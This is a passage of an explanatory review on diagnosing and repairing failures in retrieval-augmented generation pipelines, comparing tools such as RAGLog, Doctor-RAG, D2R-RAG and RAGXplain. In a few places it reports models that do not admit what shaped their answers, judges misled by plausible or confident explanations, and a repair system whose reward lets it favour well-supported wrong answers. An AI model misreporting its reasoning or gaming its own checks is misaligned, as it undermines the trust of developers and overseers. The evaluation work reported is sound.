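| RAGEC | Fixed rules | An error type that a language model picks after the rules have chosen the stage |
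| Doctor-RAG | A small language model | Reasoning from the same model, which learned to reproduce a larger model's reasoning |

RAGLog's classifiers also use rules and comparisons of meaning, which produce numbers but no text, so the explanation can omit what decided the verdict. This is probably more common with planted faults than with ordinary ones, because the comparisons of meaning matter much more for planted faults.

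The separation also makes RAGLog easier to audit, because a developer can change one measurement and recalculate the verdict without calling a language model again. Suppose RAGLog flags the retriever and explains that no chunk contains the number of days. The three statistical models give probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.50. The weighted average is

⅓ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.70 + ⅙ × 0.60 = 0.65

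The developer then changes the relevant measurement to "found". If the probabilities drop to 0.30, 0.30 and 0.36, the average is 0.32 and the flag disappears, so the verdict depended on the stated reason. If the average stays above 0.50, the other measurements were enough to raise the flag on their own.

That second result would need careful interpretation, because RAGLog's checks overlap. Naveed and colleagues found that removing any one of the three generator checks lowered the F1 score by at most 0.013, so a reason can contribute to a verdict without being necessary for it. The audit also covers only the last step, so it doesn't show why the language model assigned, say, 90% confidence to the judgment that no chunk answered the question.

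RAGEC's choice of stage is easier to explain, since the tool could print its rule and the number of evidence chunks that passed each stage. The error type is a poor substitute for that explanation, because the language model that picks the type usually has to assume that the chosen stage was at fault.

Separate parts are therefore acceptable in themselves, but they become a problem when a tool presents text from one part as the reason for a decision that another part made.

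In Doctor-RAG, Jiao and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3.5-Plus, write out its reasoning about failed runs, and trained models of about 8 billion parameters to write similar reasoning before giving a verdict. This order means the reasoning can influence the verdict. But a small model might also learn to choose the verdict from superficial clues and merely imitate the style of the large model's reasoning.

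Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning. One inserted sentence told the model to avoid Einstein because propagandists had misused his name. The models named the expected item more than 99% of the time without an inserted sentence, and 7–44% of the time with one.

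The reasoning clearly mattered, but the models often didn't report it afterwards. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the three models gave the inserted reason in 14%, 35% and 71% of cases. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, they gave it in 1%, 5% and 18%. The researchers seem to have asked even when the item was still on the list, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the item most often.

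A developer should therefore save the reasoning a diagnoser writes before its verdict, rather than ask for an explanation later. The same kind of test would work on Doctor-RAG. If someone changes "the evidence is sufficient" to "the evidence is insufficient" in its reasoning, the verdict should change from a reasoning error to a retriever or search error.

### Do explanations help readers catch wrong verdicts?

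A good explanation should help readers reject a wrong verdict, but a fluent one may make them more likely to accept it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) cites earlier studies suggesting that people find models' explanations of their own answers convincing whether or not the explanations are accurate.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 model judges assessed wrong answers with and without an explanation. Plausible explanations lowered the rate at which the judges rejected these answers by 12.5–13.8 points. Ordinary justifications misled the judges as much as explanations written to persuade. Even after calling an answer "definitely incorrect", judges accepted it 36–39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when the explanation offered no real support. This is a concern for tools such as RAFFLES, in which models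 review another model's arguments about a failure.

A confident tone does not help readers spot wrong verdicts. *C2-Faith* (2026) examined how o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, judged steps that researchers had altered in a chain of reasoning. When the model wrongly accepted an altered step, it still used assured phrases such as "directly follows".

None of these experiments involved developers debugging a RAG system. Naveed and colleagues display RAGLog's explanations next to the full trace, which should help, but they evaluated its verdicts, not how developers use the explanations. The engineers Romero Lauro and colleagues watched tended to check retrieval first. Developers with that habit might give little scrutiny to an explanation that wrongly attributes a failure to retrieval.

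A useful experiment would give developers a mixture of right and wrong diagnoses, some with only a verdict, some with an explanation, and some with an explanation and quotations from the trace. It would need to report how many of the wrong diagnoses developers accept, not just how often they are right overall. If 80% of the diagnoses were correct, developers whom the explanations persuaded to accept every diagnosis would be 80% accurate but catch none of the errors.

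Quotations seem to make the judges' own verdicts more stable. Tapwal and colleagues had their models first write notes with exact quotations and no verdict, then score the summaries using only those notes. With the notes, padding moved the models' choices by at most 2 points, and the wording of 15–26% of explanations matched the padding. In another test, the researchers showed the models false labels and then revealed the true ones. The models changed their verdicts in 5–22% of cases with the notes and 76–85% without them.

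Part of this stability may come from calling ties. Most of the tests used two paraphrases of the same summary. Without labels or padding, the models with notes called these a tie in 82–94% of cases, while models that chose directly almost never did. But ties can't be the whole explanation, because models that considered the four criteria without notes called a tie in 71–84% of cases, and padding swayed them the most. A tie is the right verdict for two equivalent summaries, but the tests don't show that quotations help a judge when one summary is worse.

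The main advantage of a quotation is that a developer can confirm with a simple text search that it appears in the trace. Quotations work well for many generator faults, where the explanation can quote the policy's "60 days" next to the answer's "90 days". They work less well for retrieval faults, because there is nothing to quote when no chunk contains the number. The developer then has to read the chunks or trust that the diagnoser checked them.

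## Does acting on a diagnosis fix the system?

Developers can test a remedy by making the change and seeing whether the answers improve, even if they don't know how the diagnoser arrived at it. When researchers have done this, the answers have usually improved. How much the diagnosis contributed is much less clear, because rerunning the system, retrieving more passages or rewriting the prompt can also correct some answers without a diagnosis.

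### Repairing one answer at a time

Doctor-RAG, which Jiao and colleagues built for agentic RAG, diagnoses a failed run by identifying the type of error and the earliest point where the run went wrong. It then tries to repair the run by keeping everything before that point and redoing the rest.

Suppose an employee asks who heads the team that approves parental leave. The agent's first search correctly shows that the People team approves it. The agent then assumes, without evidence, that this means Payroll, searches for the head of Payroll and answers with that person's name. A small language model checks the run in a fixed order:

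1. Is the answer right apart from its wording? No, so this isn't a format error.
2. Do the retrieved passages contain enough to work out the right answer? No, so this isn't a reasoning error.
3. Did a sensible search fail to find the missing fact? No. The only search for it named the wrong team, so this is a search error and not a retriever error.

Doctor-RAG has a different repair for each error type. The first error in the run was at the second search, so Doctor-RAG keeps the result of the first search and plans new searches from there.

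| Error type | What Doctor-RAG does |
|---|---|
| Format | Writes at least ten versions of the answer's wording |
| Reasoning | Reasons again from the first faulty step, using all the passages the run retrieved |
| Retriever | Rewrites each failed query in at least three ways, retrieves more passages for each, and answers again |
| Search | Lists the facts that are still missing, then plans and runs new searches for them |

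Jiao and colleagues tested Doctor-RAG on failed runs from three agent designs, with questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. A repair counted as successful if the new answer exactly matched the reference answer. With Qwen3-8B and the ReAct design, which alternates reasoning with searching, Doctor-RAG repaired 21.8% of the failures, compared with 13.9% for RAG-Critic and 12.2% for rerunning the agent. RAG-Critic, a method from 2025, also begins with a diagnosis, but it assigns an error category to the whole run without locating the faulty step, then plans a new series of actions. With Llama-3.1-8B, Doctor-RAG repaired 12.4–17.8% of failures and the other methods 2.7–9.6%.

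Doctor-RAG was also faster because it reused part of each run. Including the time for diagnosis, it took between a quarter and three-fifths as long as rerunning the agent. RAG-Critic took 13 to 35 times as long as Doctor-RAG.

These results are encouraging, but rerunning the agent with no diagnosis achieved more than half of Doctor-RAG's repair rate. The test also favors Doctor-RAG. The diagnosis model sees the reference answer, which a deployed system would seldom have. Every run in the test had also already failed, so a repair couldn't spoil a correct answer, as it sometimes would in a deployed system.

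The format repairs are a bigger problem because they can raise the score without improving the system. Doctor-RAG gets credit if any of its ten or more wordings matches the reference, but a user who was told "27 years old" already had the right answer before it was changed to "27". Format errors made up 12% of the failures across all the agents and question sets, and Doctor-RAG repaired 39.5% of them. Those repairs contributed 4.7 points to its overall repair rate of 20%, or about a quarter of its successful repairs. Excluding format errors from both the failures and the repairs would lower the rate to about 17%. If the mix was similar for ReAct with Qwen3-8B, and reruns fixed no format errors, format repairs would account for about half of Doctor-RAG's 9.6-point lead over rerunning.

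Jiao and colleagues also tested the system without error types, so that every failure received the same generic repair, and without locations, so that every repair started from the beginning of the run. They report that exact-match accuracy fell by 7–11 points without types and 5–9 points without locations, although their figures for MuSiQue imply drops of only 5.1 and 2.8 points. This is better evidence for the diagnosis than the comparison with RAG-Critic, because the rest of the system stayed the same. But some of the loss without types presumably came from the format errors again, since a generic repair wouldn't produce ten wordings.

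### Does a correct diagnosis lead to a repair?

Doctor-RAG's diagnosis model matched Qwen3.5-Plus's label for the error type in 81.3% of 3,131 failures. Always choosing "retriever error" would have scored 52%. The diagnosis model was trained to reproduce Qwen3.5-Plus's reasoning, and the score involves no human labels, so the 81.3% measures how well a small model imitates a large one. If the large model tends to confuse two error types, the small one probably does too, and those shared mistakes would count as correct.

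Doctor-RAG repaired 22.1% of the failures where the diagnosis matched the label and 10.5% of those where it didn't. Jiao and colleagues take this as confirmation that an accurate diagnosis matters for repair.

A gap like this can appear even if the diagnosis has no effect on the repair. Suppose a system repairs 40% of easy failures and 10% of hard ones, whether or not the diagnosis is correct, and that it correctly diagnoses 90% of the easy failures but only 50% of the hard ones. With 100 failures of each kind, the correctly diagnosed group contains 90 easy and 50 hard failures, and the system repairs 36 + 5 = 41 of those 140, or 29%. The misdiagnosed group contains 10 easy and 50 hard failures, and it repairs 4 + 5 = 9 of those 60, or 15%. The 14-point gap arises only because the correctly diagnosed group has a larger share of easy failures.

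Comparing failures of the same type removes part of this problem. The last column below comes from a more direct test, in which Jiao and colleagues took the 587 misdiagnosed failures and repaired them again using the labels from Qwen3.5-Plus. (Because of rounding, the gaps may differ slightly from the percentages beside them.)

| Error type | Failures | Repaired, diagnosis matched | Repaired, diagnosis didn't match | Gap, in points | Gain from correcting the diagnosis, in points |
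|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 376 | 41.3% | 11.1% | 30.2 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning | 420 | 26.5% | 15.8% | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Retriever | 1,633 | 17.7% | 12.2% | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Search | 702 | 16.5% | 7.2% | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| All | 3,131 | 22.1% | 10.5% | 11.7 | 2.6 |

The gap is largest for format errors, but only 19 of these were misdiagnosed, and Doctor-RAG repaired about two of them. The mix of error types also inflates the overall gap, because search errors, the hardest to repair, made up 45% of the misdiagnosed failures but only 17% of the correctly diagnosed ones. If Doctor-RAG had repaired misdiagnosed failures as often as correctly diagnosed ones of the same type, it would have repaired 19.8% of them, compared with 22.1% of the correctly diagnosed failures. The mix accounts for that difference, which leaves a gap of about 9 points.

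The remaining gap could still reflect differences in difficulty among cases of the same type. The direct test avoids this problem by comparing two diagnoses of the same failures. Correcting the diagnosis raised the number of repaired answers from 101 to 116 out of 587 (17.2% to 19.8%), a small gain that could be partly or wholly due to chance.

These results also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The 587 failures had a repair rate of 10.5% in the first comparison but 17.2% in the direct test, apparently with the same wrong diagnoses. With the 17.2% rate, the overall gap would have been about 5 points instead of nearly 12. For reasoning errors, the gap would have reversed, because the direct test repaired 33.3% of the misdiagnosed ones, above the 26.5% repair rate for those diagnosed correctly.

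The small gain from correcting the diagnosis makes sense, though, because 364 of the 587 mistakes confused retriever errors with search errors, and Doctor-RAG repairs both by searching again. Reasoning and format errors need different repairs, and correcting the diagnosis improved results on those by more than 5 points. A developer probably benefits much more from knowing whether to search again or reread the passages already found than from knowing exactly why a search failed.

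### When retrieving more works just as well

Doctor-RAG needs a reference answer for its diagnosis. Hashemifar, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints*, describe a system that doesn't, called D2R-RAG. It checks every answer and tries one repair if it detects a failure. It assigns the first failure type that fits:

1. **Wrong relation**, if facts extracted from the answer conflict with a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relations between them.
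2. **Insufficient evidence**, if the passages neither support nor contradict the question, which a small model judges by treating the question as a statement.
3. **Wrong response**, if the passages don't support the answer.
4. **Label mismatch**, which applies only when the task is to verify a claim, if the verdict conflicts with the passages.

D2R-RAG can then reword the question, switch on a reranker, change the number of passages, switch between keyword and embedding search, or refresh the index. It learns from experience which repair to choose. For each repair *a*, it calculates

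Score(*a*) = *x* · *θ*ₐ + *α* √(*x*ᵀ *A*ₐ⁻¹ *x*)

where *x* is a list of numbers describing the question, the diagnosis and the remaining time and memory. The first term predicts how well the repair will work, using weights *θ*ₐ learned from earlier attempts. The second term adds a bonus for repairs that the system has seldom tried in similar situations, with *A*ₐ recording past attempts and *α* setting the size of the bonus. D2R-RAG chooses the repair with the highest score. This method is called LinUCB.

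Hashemifar and colleagues also tested a version that uses Thompson sampling, which they call "context-free". It still uses the diagnosis to decide whether to attempt a repair, but chooses the repair based on how well each one has worked overall. They compared both versions with three simpler methods on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, and on HotpotQA. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers.

| Method | FEVER, correct | HotpotQA, exact match | Seconds per question (FEVER / HotpotQA) |
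|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 56.3% | 36.2% | 1.16 / 1.52 |
| Rewording every question | 56.7% | 39.8% | 1.32 / 1.60 |
| Retrieving 20 passages for every question | 61.8% | 40.6% | 1.35 / 1.52 |
| D2R-RAG, LinUCB | 60.8% | 39.8% | 1.47 / 3.41 |
| D2R-RAG, Thompson sampling | 61.5% | 40.4% | 1.14 / 2.37 |

Both versions of D2R-RAG clearly beat ordinary RAG, but retrieving 20 passages for every question, with no diagnosis, was slightly more accurate than either. The published counts add up to 1,000 FEVER claims and 500 HotpotQA questions, so this simpler method led the LinUCB version of D2R-RAG by ten claims and four questions. The three methods are best regarded as tied on accuracy. Their scores for relevance and support also differed by less than 1.5 points, sometimes in D2R-RAG's favor. Compared with always retrieving 20 passages, the Thompson sampling version was faster and used slightly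 less memory on FEVER, but both versions were slower and used more memory on HotpotQA.

Using the diagnosis to choose the repair didn't help either, since LinUCB did no better than Thompson sampling. It's not entirely clear how much Thompson sampling ignored the diagnosis, because Hashemifar and colleagues also report that both versions learned to choose similar repairs for each failure type. They conclude that reliability improves most when repairs target specific failures, but their results don't support this.

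The diagnoses may simply have been too inaccurate to help. The check for support accepted 977 of the 1,000 FEVER answers in the LinUCB run, and 377 of those were wrong. The knowledge graph had nothing to compare with the answer for about 80% of FEVER claims and 66% of HotpotQA questions. These signals also determine what D2R-RAG learns:

Reward = ¼ (no failure detected + facts consistent + 2 × answer supported) × cost factor

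Each item in brackets is 1 or 0, and the cost factor shrinks as a repair uses more time or memory. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so D2R-RAG can learn to prefer repairs that pass its own checks, including repairs that produce well-supported wrong answers.

Retrieving more passages doesn't always help, since the small generator in Muthyam's pipeline did much worse with five chunks than with three. But doing so is easy to try, so any diagnostic system should have to outperform it.

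A developer can also test a repair before adopting it. The repair cards that Murugaraj and colleagues designed, for example, let a developer rerun a case in a sandbox with the proposed change. Because a second attempt can succeed by luck, the developer should also rerun the case without the change. On the researchers' benchmark, the cards produced with keyword search were mainly for noisy passages. Embedding search, alone or combined with keyword search, left fewer cases. In most of these, either the search had found too little for a question with several parts, or the generator had underused the evidence.

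### Advice for a whole pipeline

Repairing answers one by one leaves the cause in place, so the next employee who asks about leave may get the same wrong answer. *RAGXplain* describes a tool, developed at the website-building company Wix, that starts with six scores and recommends lasting changes to the pipeline.

| Score | What the LLM judge assesses |
|---|---|
| Context relevancy | Whether the passages help to answer the question |
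| Context recall | Whether the passages contain the essential information in the reference answer |
| Context adherence | Whether the answer uses only information from the passages |
| Answer relevancy | Whether the answer addresses the question |
| Factuality | Whether the answer contains the essential information in the reference answer |
| Grading note | Whether the answer has a suitable structure |

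GPT-5 mini rates every answer from 1 to 5 on each measure and gives a short explanation. The tool divides the ratings by five, so the lowest score is 0.2. For each measure, the larger GPT-5.1 then reads the average score and 20 sample answers from the low, middle and high scores, and writes a paragraph on what is going wrong. Finally, GPT-5.1 reads these paragraphs, two examples per measure and the pipeline's settings, and writes up to four ranked recommendations, each with the problem, its likely cause, the evidence and the steps to take. A report on 500 questions costs about four dollars and takes four to six minutes.

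The researchers tested the tool on five sets of questions, starting each time with the default pipeline of FlashRAG, an open-source toolkit. This pipeline found five passages by keyword search, with no reranker, and told the generator to act as "a friendly AI Assistant". The researchers read the report for each set, changed the pipeline by hand and ran it once more on the same questions.

| Questions | Number | Main changes |
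|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | Revised short-answer prompt; 8 passages |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | Embedding search and a reranker added; 8 passages |
| WikiPassageQA | 416 | Long-answer prompt; 10 passages |
| ASQA | 948 | Embedding search and a reranker added; new prompt; 10 passages |
| WixQA | 200 | Long-answer prompt designed for Wix's support questions; 8 passages |

For ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the report recommended retrieving more evidence, keeping answers closer to that evidence and putting the direct answer first. One test question was "Who played eric's sister on that '70s show?" The original pipeline returned a question about whether the user meant Eric Forman, along with the name of the actor who played him. The changed pipeline returned the names of the two actresses who played the sister.

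The researchers didn't adopt all of the report's recommendations, which included banning information from outside the passages and using a second model to check for unsupported statements. In the new prompt, the researchers tell the generator to explain its answer using the passages and to copy names and numbers exactly, but they don't ban outside information, and the listed changes don't include a second model. The test therefore measures the effect of the changes these researchers chose to make, and another team might have chosen differently.

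Four of the nine published measures show the main pattern.

| Questions | Context recall | Context adherence | Factuality | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.73 → 0.87 | 0.55 → 0.82 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.45 → 0.33 |
| HotpotQA | 0.81 → 0.89 | 0.43 → 0.61 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.52 → 0.40 |
| WikiPassageQA | 0.60 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.91 | 0.23 → 0.28 |
| ASQA | 0.69 → 0.87 | 0.81 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.79 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
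| WixQA | 0.82 → 0.94 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.92 → 0.97 | 0.29 → 0.36 |

The large gains were in finding evidence and basing answers on it. Factuality, which is closest to what users care about, rose by only 0.03 to 0.06. The 0.04 gain on HotpotQA is equivalent to moving five in every hundred answers from the lowest rating to the highest.

### Longer answers or worse ones?

F1 fell sharply on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the two largest sets. *RAGXplain* attributes this to longer answers. The reference answers in these sets are often only a word or two, and F1 penalizes every extra word even if the answer is correct.

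One of the published examples shows how large this effect can be. Asked when Red Bull came to the United States, the pipeline answered, "It entered the United States via California in 1997." The reference answer is "1997". Leaving out "the", as the usual scoring rules do, the answer has eight words, one of which matches. Precision is 1/8, recall is 1, and

F1 = 2 × (1/8 × 1) / (1/8 + 1) = 0.22

A bare "1997" would have scored an F1 of 1, while a two-word answer containing it would have scored 0.67. A few extra words can therefore lower F1 a lot.

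The pattern across the five sets also fits this explanation, because F1 rose on the three sets that call for long answers. But some answers may also have gotten worse. The factuality judge is instructed to ignore extra text unless it would mislead the user, so a longer answer has more chances to include the right fact, with little penalty for the rest. Tapwal and colleagues found that padding can also influence a judge's scores directly, at least when the judge is a small model. So F1 probably understates the quality of the new answers, and the factuality score may overstate it.

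More refusals could also have lowered F1. For HotpotQA, the report's most urgent recommendation was to answer only from the passages and to say so when the passages don't contain the answer. A refusal shares almost no words with a reference answer, yet the grading-note judge has to give it full marks. But frequent refusals would normally lower factuality too, and factuality rose, so they probably weren't the main cause.

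The researchers could settle the question with the answers they already have. A model could strip each old and new answer down to the fact it states, and a program could compare those facts with the references. If length is the whole explanation, the new answers should match at least as often as the old ones. Reporting precision and recall separately would also help, because extra words lower precision but can't lower recall.

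### What a before-and-after test leaves open

Even if the new answers are better, the test doesn't show that the report caused the improvement. On every set, the researchers increased the number of passages from five to eight or ten. If the search method stays the same, eight passages include the original five, so context recall is almost certain to rise. Embedding search, rerankers and stricter prompts are also standard upgrades, so an engineer who had never seen the report might well have made the same changes to such a basic pipeline. The researchers didn't compare changes made with and without the report, and neither did Leung and colleagues in their improvement test with RAGEC.

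The judges that diagnosed the pipeline also graded the result. GPT-5.1 is given a description of each measure before it writes its advice, so some of the advice may improve the scores more than the answers. To check the judges, two trained annotators each rated 50 WixQA answers, using the judges' prompts as instructions. The human and judge ratings for factuality agreed well on which answers were better (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.86). They differed by an average of 0.04 on the scale in the results table, which is about as large as the gains in factuality. Random differences would largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, but a consistent bias toward longer answers would not. The check also didn't cover Natural Questions or HotpotQA, where factuality and F1 disagree.

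Using the same questions for diagnosis and grading seems a less serious problem. The changes were broad, such as a new prompt or three more passages, and can't have encoded thousands of answers. The result could still be somewhat too optimistic, especially on the 200 WixQA questions. *RAGXplain* acknowledges this and lists a separate set of test questions and "matched-effort controls" as future work.

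### Isolating the value of the diagnosis

A better experiment would give several engineers the same pipeline, tools and time, and vary only the information they receive.

| Group | Information |
|---|---|
| Standard upgrades | The pipeline and a sample of its wrong answers |
| Scores | The same, plus the six scores |
| Real report | The same, plus the report on this pipeline |
| Mismatched report | The same as the scores group, plus an equally detailed report on a different pipeline |

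The mismatched report matters because any well-written report might remind engineers to add a reranker or rewrite the prompt. Suppose the original pipeline answers 60% of new questions correctly. After the changes, it answers 68% correctly with standard upgrades, 68% with scores, 69% with a mismatched report and 72% with the real one. The real report's gain would be 12 points over the original pipeline but only 4 over standard upgrades. Only 3 of those 4 points would come from diagnosing this particular pipeline, since the mismatched report also beats standard upgrades by 1 point.

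The experiment would need pipelines with different weaknesses, including some that the standard upgrades don't fix, such as an outdated policy in the document collection or a prompt that makes the generator refuse too often. If every pipeline needed more passages, all the groups would do well and the diagnosis would have little chance to help. The final questions should be new, and the human graders shouldn't know which group produced each answer. They should also count the answers that were correct before the change and wrong after it.

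The number of engineers and pipelines matters more than the number of questions. Testing one changed pipeline on the 7,405 HotpotQA questions measures its performance precisely, but it is still only one example of what people do with a report. With only two engineers in each group, a useless report could easily look good because the pair who received it were more skilled.

Repairs to single answers can be tested the same way, without engineers. Researchers could randomly assign each failed run to the repair that matches its diagnosis, a randomly chosen repair, a new search that retrieves more passages, or a plain rerun, with the same computing time for each. They should also include some runs with correct answers and count it against a method when it makes those answers wrong.
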